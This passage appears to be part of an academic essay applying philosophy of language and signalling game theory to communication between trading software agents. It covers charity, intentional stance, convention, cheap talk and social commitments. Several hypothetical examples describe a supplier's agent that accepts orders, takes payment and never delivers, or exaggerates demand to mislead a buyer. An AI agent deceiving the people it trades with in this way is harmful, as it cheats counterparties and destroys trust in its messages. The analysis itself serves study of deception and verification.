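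The last step is risky because people hold false sentences true. Whether someone holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and believes what she would believe in his position, especially about things in plain view. She can still attribute a false belief to him when his circumstances make the belief reasonable. Davidson thought that if someone's behaviour is not consistent enough, there is nothing to interpret, so he did not see the assumption of rationality as a kindness or a hypothesis to test.

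The buyer can treat an agent that sends "accept" as believing "we can fill this order", even though "accept" is not itself a statement. Suppose the agent normally accepts orders only when the warehouse has enough stock, but one Monday it accepts an order for 100 units when the warehouse is empty. Either "accept" means something weaker than the buyer thought, or the agent had a false belief about its stock. If its stock list was last updated on Friday, the false belief is the better explanation, and the buyer can keep interpreting the word as before.

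Suppose a supplier always answers "accept" and never delivers. Charity does not require the buyer to interpret the word as an honest refusal, though it may seem to, because Davidson's interpreter has to make sense of everything the agent does. If the supplier also takes payment as soon as it accepts, answers complaints with "the lorry is on its way", and refuses every shop that wants to pay on delivery, a plan to deceive shops explains its behaviour better than an unusual meaning for one word does. The buyer can therefore have good evidence of a lie without seeing inside the agent. Some researchers leave intent out altogether. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), for example, defines deception between AI agents as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief.

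Davidson later argued that meaning requires at least two creatures that respond to the same things and to each other's responses. He called this three-way relation between two speakers and a common world "triangulation" (quoted in James, *Triangulating Triangulation*). Someone who says "Gavagai" might be responding to the rabbit, to the light it reflects or to activity in his own eyes. A second person who reacts to the same rabbit helps single out the rabbit as the cause. Davidson even claimed that a Robinson Crusoe who had spent his whole life alone would have no thoughts. According to the philosopher Montminy, Davidson had two reasons: interaction is necessary to pick out the relevant cause, and nobody could acquire the concept of objective truth without it.

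The claim about Crusoe is extreme, but the problem of identifying what causes an answer is familiar in trade. A supplier's agent may answer "accept" because there are 100 tents on a shelf or because a number in a database is at least 100. The buyer cannot tell which while the number is right. If both firms can check the shelf and dispute the count, they can find out when the number is wrong and agree on whether "accept" depends on the tents or the number.

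### Changing an interpretation during a conversation

Davidson argued in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* that people can understand words they have no advance theory for. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Hearers can work out what she means even if they have never heard anyone use the words that way. This suggests that a radical interpreter doesn't need a complete theory of a language before she can talk to anyone.

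In Davidson's account, a hearer's "prior theory" is how the hearer is prepared to interpret a speaker, and the hearer's "passing theory" is how the hearer actually interprets an utterance. The speaker's prior theory is what the speaker believes the hearer's prior theory is, and the speaker's passing theory is the one the speaker intends the hearer to use. They understand each other completely when their passing theories agree, even if their prior theories differed.

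A supplier's agent might write "We except your order for 100 tents, and the lorry will arrive on Tuesday." Under the buyer's prior theory, to except an order is to exclude it, and a program that only looked up the word would record a refusal. But the promised delivery makes that interpretation unlikely, so the buyer adopts a passing theory in which "except" means "accept".

Davidson found no strict rules for arriving at a passing theory, which he said people reach by "wit, luck, and wisdom". He concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what many philosophers had supposed, a shared system of rules that people learn in advance. According to Lepore and Ludwig, Michael Dummett replied that this argument, if it succeeded, would undermine Davidson's own work on language.

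Davidson's examples show that people can communicate successfully while breaking the rules, but not that they could do so without rules. He accepted that previous learning is essential for reaching a passing theory. He also noted that someone ordering a crate of lemons may know so little about the hearer that they can only assume standard usage. Buyers in an open system are often in that position. They can start with the standard meaning of "accept" and change their interpretation when something in the exchange gives them reason to.

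The theory also limits the excuses a supplier can make. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument". According to Davidson, he cannot mean this, because he knows Alice has no way to interpret him that way. Speakers can give a word a new meaning only if they believe their hearers have enough clues to work it out. If a supplier knew that buyers took "accept" to mean the goods would come, and gave them no clue to the contrary, it cannot later say it only meant "order received".

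### Beliefs that predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made successful prediction the test of whether something has beliefs. He distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to further its goals.

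In one of Dennett's examples, a woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. A person who hears only her side of the call can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. Dennett imagined a Martian who makes the same prediction by calculating the movements of particles, including how the car will slow down at a junction to avoid a crash. He argued that a Martian who used only physics would miss a real pattern in human behaviour.

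Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs. He did not count a lectern as a believer, even though we could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He argued that the stance adds nothing in this case, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay where it was.

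A buyer can take the intentional stance towards a supplier's agent by assuming that it wants profitable sales and knows its own stock. The buyer can then predict what the agent will do in situations that are not in the record. If a port strike doubles the price of tents, for example, the agent will probably look for a way out of orders it accepted at the old price. If predictions like this usually come true, the buyer can conclude that the agent has those goals and beliefs, and that it intends to deliver when doing so serves its goals. Dennett considers this an objective fact about the agent, not just a convenient way of talking.

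An observer can still get the intention wrong. For the supplier that delivers 100 orders and then stops, "it intends to cheat" is a better interpretation than "it intends to deliver" only because it also predicts that deliveries will stop after the hundredth. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of an agent might be about equally good overall, and that there might then be no fact about exactly what the agent believes and wants, though he thought this hardly ever mattered in practice with people.

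He started from desires that people ought to have, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain. It is less obvious what a supplier's agent ought to want. It might aim for its firm's profit, as many completed sales as possible, or the approval of whoever is writing to it. These goals lead to different predictions about its behavior when the warehouse is nearly empty.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke questioned whether anything a speaker has done can determine what they mean. He considered someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and must now work out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what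 makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

The same could happen with "accept". A supplier that has never had an order for more than 500 units might accept an order for 600 and send five. If the shop complained, the supplier could say that "accept" had always meant it would send the full number for orders up to 500 and five units for anything larger.

Under Moore's theorem, finite behaviour also fits many machines, but another experiment could rule some of them out. Kripke's sceptic claims that even complete knowledge of the speaker would not settle what the speaker means. If the supplier's code contained an instruction to send five units for large orders, we still could not tell whether the instruction was part of the meaning of "accept" or a bug.

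Kripke objected to the natural reply that people mean addition by "plus" because they are disposed to give the sum, even for numbers they have never encountered. People are also disposed to make mistakes, he argued, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add. More importantly, a disposition determines what someone will answer, but not what they ought to answer. Predictive and normative expectations differ in the same way.

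Preferring simple rules does not answer the sceptic either. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what the person meant.

Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, appeals to the community. A community says that someone means addition by "plus" if the person's answers agree with its own often enough, and corrects the person when they do not. Similarly, buyers can reject the supplier's excuse because traders treat "accept" as covering the whole order. But the community's past use is also finite, so it fits as many strange rules as one person's does. The solution relies on people in fact agreeing about new cases, though no further fact guarantees that they will. When agents from different makers start using a new kind of message, there may not yet be enough agreement to say that one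 of them has misused it.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two speakers could behave identically while only one understood anything. He described a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. It would seem intelligent to anyone who talked to it, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers.

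Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if conversations lasted only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, it would have to store 10^100 of them, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block replied that this did not matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He argued that if the machine is even conceivable, there must be more to being intelligent than behaving intelligently.

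Quine held that what happens inside a speaker between outward checks makes no difference, so on his view it is hard to deny that the machine has mastered the language. Davidson could deny this by appealing to triangulation. The programmers stored the answers in advance, so the machine has never responded to a rabbit or a tent, and its words have at most the connection to such things that the programmers' words had. On Grice's account, too, any meaning in the answers would have to come from the programmers' intentions.

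Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests another reply. A simple thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train as well as the heat in a room, so its states are hardly about temperature in particular. If engineers gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would need a far more complex internal structure and would work in fewer other settings with each addition. Dennett concluded that predictable behaviour across many situations severely constrains an agent's internal structure. This gives observers some reason to infer understanding from versatile behaviour in machines that can actually exist, though it does not refute Block, whose machine need only be conceivable.

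David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), proposes working out what AI systems believe and want from their internal mechanisms as well as their behaviour. Inspecting those mechanisms would reveal that Block's machine only looks up stored replies, but a buyer usually cannot inspect the mechanisms of a supplier's agent.

The buyer can't infer much from a short exchange about an order, because a supplier's system could produce the same replies from a lookup table. A table for orders of up to 1,000 units and stock levels from 0 to 1,000 has about a million entries, which fit easily on a phone. If "accept" in that table also makes the warehouse set the goods aside, the buyer can plan a routine delivery without caring whether the system understands the word. Understanding will matter when the buyer asks for half the tents now and the rest after a port strike, because the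 table has no entry for that request.

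## How shared signals arise from mutual expectations

Quine's linguist studied people who already used "Gavagai" in a settled way, but agents from different makers may have no settled usage to discover. Suppose the supplier's agent starts marking some offers with a new code, K7. The buyer's agent cannot decide how to respond until it knows when the supplier's agent will send the code, but the supplier's agent cannot decide that until it knows what the response will be.

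The sociologist Talcott Parsons called this problem double contingency. *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency* (Vanderstraeten, 2002) traces the term to two books from 1951, in which Parsons used it to distinguish dealing with people from dealing with things. A hungry person has expectations about food, but the food has none about the person. A friend has expectations too and reacts according to them, so anyone who wants something from a friend has to anticipate what the friend expects. The friend has to do the same, and if each waits for the other to act first, neither can act.

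Parsons thought that a common culture solved the problem, because people who have learned the same symbols and norms can expect appropriate reactions from each other. Vanderstraeten objects that this assumes the culture without explaining how it arose. We also cannot safely assume that programs from rival firms share a culture.

In *Social Systems* (1984), Luhmann described two black boxes that "by whatever accident, come to have dealings with one another". Neither can calculate what the other will do, but either can make a move and learn from what follows. Esposito recalls Parsons's example of a stalemate in a train compartment, which ends when somebody starts talking about something. The remark rules out many topics and makes many replies possible.

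The code K7 could acquire its meaning in the same way. Perhaps the first K7 offer arrived in the morning, the buyer's agent answered that afternoon, and the supplier's agent kept to its price. If this happens a few more times, the buyer's agent will expect K7 offers to hold for the day, and the supplier's agent will expect the buyer's agent to expect it. The agents never explicitly agreed on this, and K7 could just as well have come to mean that an offer holds for two days.

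Parsons mostly used "contingent" to mean "dependent on something else". Luhmann used it for anything that could have been otherwise, and in that sense double contingency never goes away, since the buyer may answer the next K7 offer a week late. He also accepted that people never meet without some assumptions about each other, so a completely undetermined encounter is only a limiting case. His account explains how an exchange can start, but not how likely the parties are to end up with a useful signal or what happens when one of them would gain by misleading the other.

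### Algorithms as communication partners

Luhmann defined communication from the receiver's side, as taking place when somebody takes someone else to have meant to convey something, whatever that person really had in mind. Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, gives the example of a man who waves away a fly while an onlooker thinks he is waving goodbye. They have communicated by Luhmann's definition, even though on Grice's account the man meant nothing by the gesture.

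This definition seems well suited to opaque agents because it does not require the two sides to share a thought. But without some limit, every informative object would count as a communication partner. People learn the time from a watch, yet they don't get angry with a slow one or wonder what it intends. Esposito therefore asks whether interacting with an algorithm involves double contingency, in which each side responds to what the other might do.

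Esposito thinks that a robotic toy offers only a surrogate, because a child projects feelings onto it and sees their own behaviour reflected. A learning algorithm is different because it reflects other people. Google's original ranking method, for example, ignored the content of web pages and counted the links that other users had made to them, giving more weight to links from important pages. Someone who searches therefore encounters other people's choices, which the algorithm did not intend. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency" but leaves open whether to count it as communication or use another word.

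A Bielefeld University summary of her later article, published in 2026, describes large language models themselves as communication partners that can respond autonomously to what each user asks.

Several scholars replied to a 2021 interview with Esposito in *Systems Theory and Algorithmic Futures* (Esposito, Sold and Zimmermann), and her printed response reports their main points. Bernd Porr recalled Ashby's view that something is a black box if it is obscure to a particular observer, whatever it is like inside. Manfred Füllsack noted that some established statistical methods had also long seemed opaque. Esposito agreed, but saw something new in self-teaching algorithms, which even their programmers cannot follow. Wiebke Loosen and Armin Scholl argued that an algorithm can carry out its instructions correctly and still produce a result nobody should want. Bruno Clarke attributed many recent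 successes to programmers who had stopped trying to build machines that understand.

Nearly all the examples in this debate include a person. Esposito holds that communication needs participants who think, even though it does not consist of their thoughts. When a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent settle an order that no person reads, it is unclear who understands it. A theory of signals that does not rely on understanding would avoid this question.

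### Conventions without an agreement

The agents would need some language to agree on a meaning for K7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly imagine a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis showed how a convention could exist without any agreement.

He began with coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in several ways and care mainly that they do match. Two friends who want to eat together might go to Luigi's or Fabio's, and they don't mind which as long as both choose the same one. Lewis called a regularity in the behaviour of a population a convention if, whenever a certain situation recurs among its members:

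1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, as long as at least all but one do; and
5. there is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer all to follow, as long as at least all but one did.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

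The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. In his foreword to Lewis's *Convention*, Quine wrote that "big" could have meant "small" for all we care. The second and fourth conditions make conventions stable, because someone who expects everyone else to drive on the right has a good reason to do so too. Lewis had groups in mind, but *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single individual can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. An agent that leaves notes for its next session would need such conventions.

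The expectations described so far are predictive. Lewis thought that conventions also tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one goes against what others expect and prefer, and they are likely to respond with reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because people could follow a Lewisian convention without thinking that anyone ought to. Programs could certainly do so. The agents in a market might all treat K7 as good for the day but have no way to complain about one that didn't.

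### Two states, two signals and two acts

Lewis applied this idea to signals. In his example, a sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the church tower to let Paul Revere know. Both men want Revere to give the right warning, but the lanterns work only if the sexton and Revere use the same code.

The smallest interesting case has two states, two signals and two acts. Suppose the supplier's warehouse has tents on half of all mornings, at random. The supplier's agent sees whether there are tents and sends A or B. The buyer's agent sees only the letter, and either waits for a delivery or buys elsewhere. Both firms gain 1 if the buyer waits when there are tents or buys elsewhere when there are none. Otherwise they gain nothing.

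Each side has four possible rules, which gives 16 combinations. Their average payoffs to each firm are:

| Supplier's rule | Wait on A, go elsewhere on B | Go elsewhere on A, wait on B | Always wait | Always go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for tents, B for none | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B for tents, A for none | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two combinations with a payoff of 1 are signalling systems. A means there are tents in one system, and B means it in the other. Nothing about the letters favours either system, but once both sides are using one, a side that changes its rule alone gets a lower payoff.

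If the supplier always sends A and the buyer always waits, the letter carries no information, and they gain ½ on average. This is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its rule alone. If the supplier started sending informative letters, the buyer would ignore them, and if the buyer started responding to the letter, it would still always receive A. There are four such equilibria, one for each pairing of a constant signal with a constant act. They are weaker, since a side that changes its rule alone doesn't lose anything either.

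### Reaching a signalling system without beliefs

Lewis thought that agents first settle on a convention by chance, by agreement or because one option stands out. He took this last idea from Thomas Schelling, who asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. K7 does not stand out in this way for any particular use.

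The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that shared signals can arise without salience. He used a model from evolutionary biology called replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the average for the whole population. The agents in the model don't need any beliefs about one another.

A simplified version of the warehouse example shows how this works. Imagine many suppliers and many buyers who meet at random, and leave out the rules that ignore the state or the letter. Let x be the share of suppliers that use A for tents, and y the share of buyers that wait on A. A supplier that uses A for tents then earns y on average, and one that uses B for tents earns 1 − y. The shares change at the rates

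dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Suppose that 60% of suppliers use A for tents but only 45% of buyers wait on A. At first, the share of suppliers using A for tents falls, because most buyers misread it. But waiting on A works better for buyers than the opposite rule, so it spreads among them, and once more than half of them do it, the share of suppliers using A for tents starts to rise. In the end everyone uses A for tents. The equations lead to this result whenever the two starting shares add up to more than 100%, and to the opposite system whenever they add up to less. If they add up to exactly 100%, each side ends up split evenly between the two codes, and buyers learn nothing from the letters.

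With two equally likely states, populations almost always reach one of the signalling systems even if the model includes all the rules. Which one they reach depends on where they start. Skyrms called this "a matter of chance, not of salience".

The economist H. Peyton Young doubted that the model applied to people, who act on beliefs and desires and don't inherit fixed strategies. Some theorists answer that people imitate whatever seems to succeed or repeat what has worked for them, which can have a similar effect. Young's doubt applies less to simple trading programs if their makers copy the best-selling versions. Experiments give the model some support even for people. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups could quickly develop shared meanings for signals in Lewis's game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the subjects' behaviour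 fitted the predictions of replicator dynamics well.

Bruner and colleagues also tested versions with more than two states or with some states more common than others, where theory predicts that shared meanings are less likely to arise. Suppose the warehouse has tents on 80% of mornings. A buyer that always waits will be right 80% of the time. A buyer that waits on A and goes elsewhere on B will be right only when its supplier uses A for tents, so following the letters is better than ignoring them only if more than 80% of suppliers use that code. If all the buyers start ignoring the letters before the suppliers have settled on a code, no code will work better for a supplier than any other, and the suppliers will have no reason to settle on one.

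With three states, agents can also get stuck with signals that only partly work. Suppose that tents may be in stock, due tomorrow or unavailable, with equal chances, that suppliers can send one of three letters, and that each state has one suitable act. Suppliers might send A for both "in stock" and "due tomorrow", and use B and C interchangeably for "unavailable". Buyers treat A as "in stock" and go elsewhere on B or C, so they are right two thirds of the time. It would help to keep C for "due tomorrow", but both sides would have to change together. A supplier that changed alone would gain nothing, because buyers would still go elsewhere on C, and a buyer that changed alone would lose whenever C meant "unavailable".

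### Whether signals presuppose rational partners

Lewis's common knowledge condition looks far too demanding for opaque agents. If I drive on the right because I know that you know that I will, I need to know a good deal about your reasoning. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticised the condition. Tyler Burge objected to another part of Lewis's analysis, his claim that people who follow a convention must know it has an alternative. Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members would follow linguistic conventions without realising that they were conventions.

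Skyrms's result supports these critics, at least about how signals arise. The suppliers and buyers in the model come to coordinate perfectly although none of them knows anything about the others' beliefs. Lewis could reply that such a population has a useful regularity but not yet a convention in his sense. That would keep his definition intact, but it would mean that agents can communicate without conventions.

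Agents can also learn from experience without assuming that others are rational. In a model called fictitious play, each agent counts how often the others have taken each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies. A buyer's agent might record that K7 offers held for the day 19 times out of 20, and plan accordingly without knowing what the supplier wants. But the method assumes that the frequencies are stable, and the supplier may be adjusting to the buyer at the same time. It would also miss simple patterns, such as a supplier keeping to its price only on odd-numbered orders.

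More sophisticated learners can detect patterns, but Robert Sugden argued that they face a further coordination problem. Any record fits many rules, as with Moore's machines and Kripke's "quus", so agents can coordinate only if they extend it in the same way. Suppose that every K7 offer has arrived on a Monday morning and the supplier has kept to its price until that evening. The buyer's agent might conclude that K7 prices hold until the end of the day, while the supplier's agent concludes that they hold until the end of Monday. The first offer to arrive on a Tuesday will cause a dispute. Sugden concluded that learning cannot replace salience, because agents need a shared sense of which patterns are natural to continue.

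I think Sugden's point limits Skyrms's result without restoring Lewis's condition.

Agents can extend a record of past signals to new cases in the same way because their makers trained them on similar material, or because they started with similar habits. Neither requires the agents to have a theory of each other's minds. But such similarity is easier to assume among people than among programs from different makers. A buyer can easily test for it by trying the signal in an unfamiliar case before anything important depends on it.

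People seem to go beyond counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Robert Hawkins and colleagues, who combined simulations with experiments and found that a model of people as Bayesian reasoners could explain why they develop different conventions with different partners. So partners who reason about each other may form signals that simpler learners would not, even if simpler learners can manage without such reasoning.

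### When interests diverge

Up to this point the supplier and the buyer have wanted the same thing. Lewis's account of language also relies on a shared interest. He held that a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by an interest in communication. Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams questioned whether such a convention exists. If everyone else is truthful and trusting, someone who wants to deceive them has a reason to lie, whereas nobody has a similar reason to drive on the left when everyone else drives on the right.

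Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a sender can convey when its interests conflict with the receiver's. They modeled what economists call cheap talk, messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot check. Suppose the supplier knows, from sales elsewhere, how many of its new tents the shop could sell. As far as the buyer knows, any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The buyer wants to order exactly as many as the shop could sell, but the supplier would like it to order 10 more.

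In the model, m is the number of tents the shop could sell and y is the number the buyer orders, both in hundreds. The buyer's loss is (y − m)² and the supplier's is (y − m − b)², where b is the supplier's bias, here 0.1. If the buyer believed exact figures, a supplier that knew the shop could sell 50 tents would say 60. The buyer would learn to subtract 10, so the supplier would have reason to add 20, and exact figures would soon be useless.

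Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose that the supplier says "low" when m is below some cutoff a, and "high" when it is above. The buyer's best response is to order the middle of the range, which is a/2 after "low" and (1 + a)/2 after "high". For the cutoff to hold, a supplier at exactly a must be indifferent between the two orders. Its ideal order, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

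a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, so a = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The buyer orders 15 tents after "low" and 65 after "high". A supplier that knows the shop could sell 20 wants an order of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "low". A supplier that knows the shop could sell 40 wants an order of 50, so it honestly says "high".

The same reasoning shows that with more than two messages, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have to be longer than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale, so the supplier can send at most two informative messages. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the formula gives a cutoff at or below zero. No range is left for "low", so the buyer orders 50 tents whatever the supplier says. Even when the bias is small, there is always another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every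 message.

A coarse signal still helps both agents. With no information, the buyer's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages it falls to about 0.031. The supplier's average loss is always the buyer's plus b², so it falls by the same amount, from about 0.093 to 0.041. The supplier's loss would fall to 0.01 if it could commit to always telling the exact truth. Its temptation to exaggerate leaves it worse off, because the buyer allows for the exaggeration.

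*Noisy talk* shows that in this version of the model, a small chance of garbled messages can make the parties better off at almost every level of bias. A buyer who knows that "low" may be an error cuts its order less, so a supplier with an unpopular tent is more willing to say "low".

### Signals that cost a liar more

Exaggeration is harder when the buyer can check the supplier's claims or when the supplier loses something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If suppliers could show the buyer their sales records, one with a popular tent would do so, and the buyer would have reason to suspect one that didn't.

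When the buyer cannot check a claim, a costly signal may make it credible instead. Suppose the shop could sell either 80 tents or 20, and only the supplier knows which. The supplier makes $30 on each tent the shop orders. If the buyer believed whatever it was told, the supplier would always say 80 and make $2,400, even when the true number was 20 and honesty would have earned it only $600.

The supplier could also offer to take back unsold tents, giving up its $30 profit on each and losing a further $20. If the tent is popular, the offer costs nothing, because the shop sells all 80. If it is unpopular, the supplier earns $600 on the 20 tents that sell and loses $1,200 on the 60 that come back, so it would do better to admit that the shop can sell only 20. The offer therefore gives the buyer evidence that the tent is popular, which the supplier's claim alone did not.

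The offer works because it costs a liar more than an honest supplier. A flat fee for claiming "80" would not distinguish the two. Being believed is worth an extra $1,800 to either supplier, so the liar would pay any fee that the honest one would. The economist Michael Spence made a similar argument about education in 1973. Even if a degree teaches nothing useful, it can show employers that its holder is able, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

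The prospect of further orders can also deter a supplier from lying, but not if it plans to leave the market tomorrow. Its offer to take back the tents is then no more reliable, unless someone can make it pay for any that are returned.

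## Commitments and promises as public undertakings

A supplier that plans to leave the market might still honour its offer to take back a shop's unsold tents if a court could make it pay. The court would first have to establish that the supplier had an obligation to the shop. Because the court could read the supplier's messages but not its intentions, the messages would have to create the obligation regardless of what the supplier was thinking. Early standards for messages between programs, such as KQML, instead defined messages in terms of mental states.

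### Messages defined by beliefs

One of the main standards came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities. FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message, including "inform". An agent i may inform an agent j that p only if

Bᵢ p ∧ ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ p ∨ Uifⱼ p).

Bᵢ p means that i believes p. Bifⱼ p means that j believes either p or its opposite, and Uifⱼ p means that j leans one way without being sure. The symbols ∧, ¬ and ∨ stand for "and", "not" and "or". So the sender must believe the message's content and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is Bⱼ p, that the receiver comes to believe the content too.

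The FIPA message closest to a supplier's "accept" in reply to an order is "agree", which is an "inform" about the sender's own intention. The supplier tells the shop that it intends to deliver 100 tents once some condition holds, such as payment. FIPA also has a message called "accept-proposal", but its sender intends the receiver to act. A program that confused the two would record that the supplier intends the shop to deliver the tents.

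These conditions rule out some useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, a supplier might write "So that's 100 tents at $90 each" to put the price on record, but the conditions don't allow it to inform the shop of this if it thinks the shop already believes it. The conditions also permit conduct that a shop would object to. A supplier can "agree" on Monday and change its mind on Tuesday without violating them, because it did intend to deliver when it sent the message.

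Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could tell if an agent was following definitions of this kind. Anyone can check that a message has the right format, but to check that the supplier used "agree" correctly, an observer would have to know what it intended and what it believed about the shop's beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent shows how little an observer can infer from behaviour alone about what an agent wants. The supplier's code may not help either. One program might store the order in a field labelled "intentions", but its maker could have given that label to anything. Another might deliver reliably without storing anything that looks like an intention.

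In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2011) give the example of a merchant who says that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday. If it doesn't arrive, the merchant may have been mistaken, may have lied, or may have been unsure and said it to close the deal. The customer could not find out which without auditing the merchant's databases, and learning that the merchant was sincere would not get the customer the shipment.

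Chopra and Singh trace the mental definitions of messages partly to programs that helped people with simple tasks such as booking train tickets. The designers of such programs could assume that users were cooperative, because a user who lied about the destination would only get the wrong ticket. Suppliers and shops have more reason to mislead each other. According to Chopra and Singh, developers use FIPA's standard message sequences but never its formal definitions.

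Their alternative, which Singh had advocated since 1998, is to define messages by how they publicly change what agents owe each other. Auctions already work this way, since the highest bidder owes the price even if he never meant to pay it.

### What the supplier owes

A social commitment is a public relation in which one agent, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, a stated outcome if a stated condition holds. Chopra and Singh write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), where the antecedent is the condition and the consequent is the outcome. Suppose the rules of a market say that a supplier's "accept" creates this commitment:

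C(supplier, shop, the shop pays $9,000, 100 tents reach the shop by Friday).

Without the deadline, a supplier that had not delivered could always say that the tents were on their way, and no one could prove from the records that it had broken the commitment.

The two firms can then change the commitment in several ways, most of which leave evidence that an outsider could examine:

| Step | Who takes it | What happens in the tent order | What an outsider can check |
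|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Supplier | It answers "accept" | The signed message |
| Detach | Shop | It pays $9,000, so the supplier now owes the tents unconditionally | The bank's record |
| Discharge | Supplier | It gets 100 tents to the shop by Friday | The number of tents on the dock |
| Cancel | Supplier | It withdraws from the deal | The message, but not the true reason |
| Release | Shop | It tells the supplier not to deliver | The message |
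| Delegate | Supplier | It passes the order to a second supplier | The instruction and the second supplier's consent |
| Assign | Shop | It transfers its claim to another shop | The message |

The discharge of a commitment is the hardest step to check from messages alone. In Chopra and Singh's example protocol, a "deliver" message from the merchant counts as establishing that the customer has the goods, which ends the commitment. A dishonest merchant could therefore end its commitments by announcing deliveries that never happened. To prevent this, the customer needs to count the goods on arrival or use a carrier that both parties accept as a witness.

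The formal rules let a debtor cancel a commitment on its own, even after the creditor has paid. Chopra and Singh propose a second commitment, to compensate the creditor if the debtor cancels or violates the first. For example, the supplier might commit to refund the shop's $9,000 and pay a further $1,000. But it could break that commitment too, and a third would have the same weakness. They conclude that the firms must eventually turn to an outside authority, such as a court or the marketplace where they met. eBay, for instance, can suspend a winning bidder who doesn't pay.

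A supplier that has run out of tents might want to delegate the order to a second supplier. It cannot do this just by announcing that the second supplier now owes the tents, because that would ignore the second supplier's autonomy. Chopra and Singh suggest that the second supplier could commit in advance to taking such orders. The rule for delegation creates a new commitment but does not specify what happens to the old one, so the shop should also ask whether the first supplier still owes the tents if the second fails to deliver them.

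Commitments let agents act in any order that fulfills those commitments. Many protocols instead prescribe a fixed sequence of messages, such as order, acceptance, delivery and payment. A shop that paid before delivery, perhaps to deduct the expense from this year's taxes, would violate that protocol even though the supplier would welcome the early payment. A shop that has only committed to pay by a certain date is free to pay early.

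The notation also shows how some deals can stall. Suppose the supplier commits to deliver if the shop pays, and the shop commits to pay if the supplier delivers. If neither acts, neither has broken a commitment, and the shop has no tents. One of them has to act first or commit unconditionally.

Two firms can still disagree about whether a message creates a commitment. A shop that quotes a price is usually offering to sell at that price, while a stockbroker's quote only reports the last trade. Chopra and Singh therefore want designers to publish what each message means in their own line of business, instead of relying on a short list of general types like FIPA's. The firms will also need to agree on what the published terms mean, such as what counts as reaching the shop.

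### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom extended the idea of commitment from deals to assertions. He described conversation as a practice in which each participant keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. Someone who asserts that a warehouse holds 100 tents is committed to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the warehouse is not empty. They are also responsible for justifying the claim if someone challenges it. Others may then repeat the claim and refer challengers to the person who first made it.

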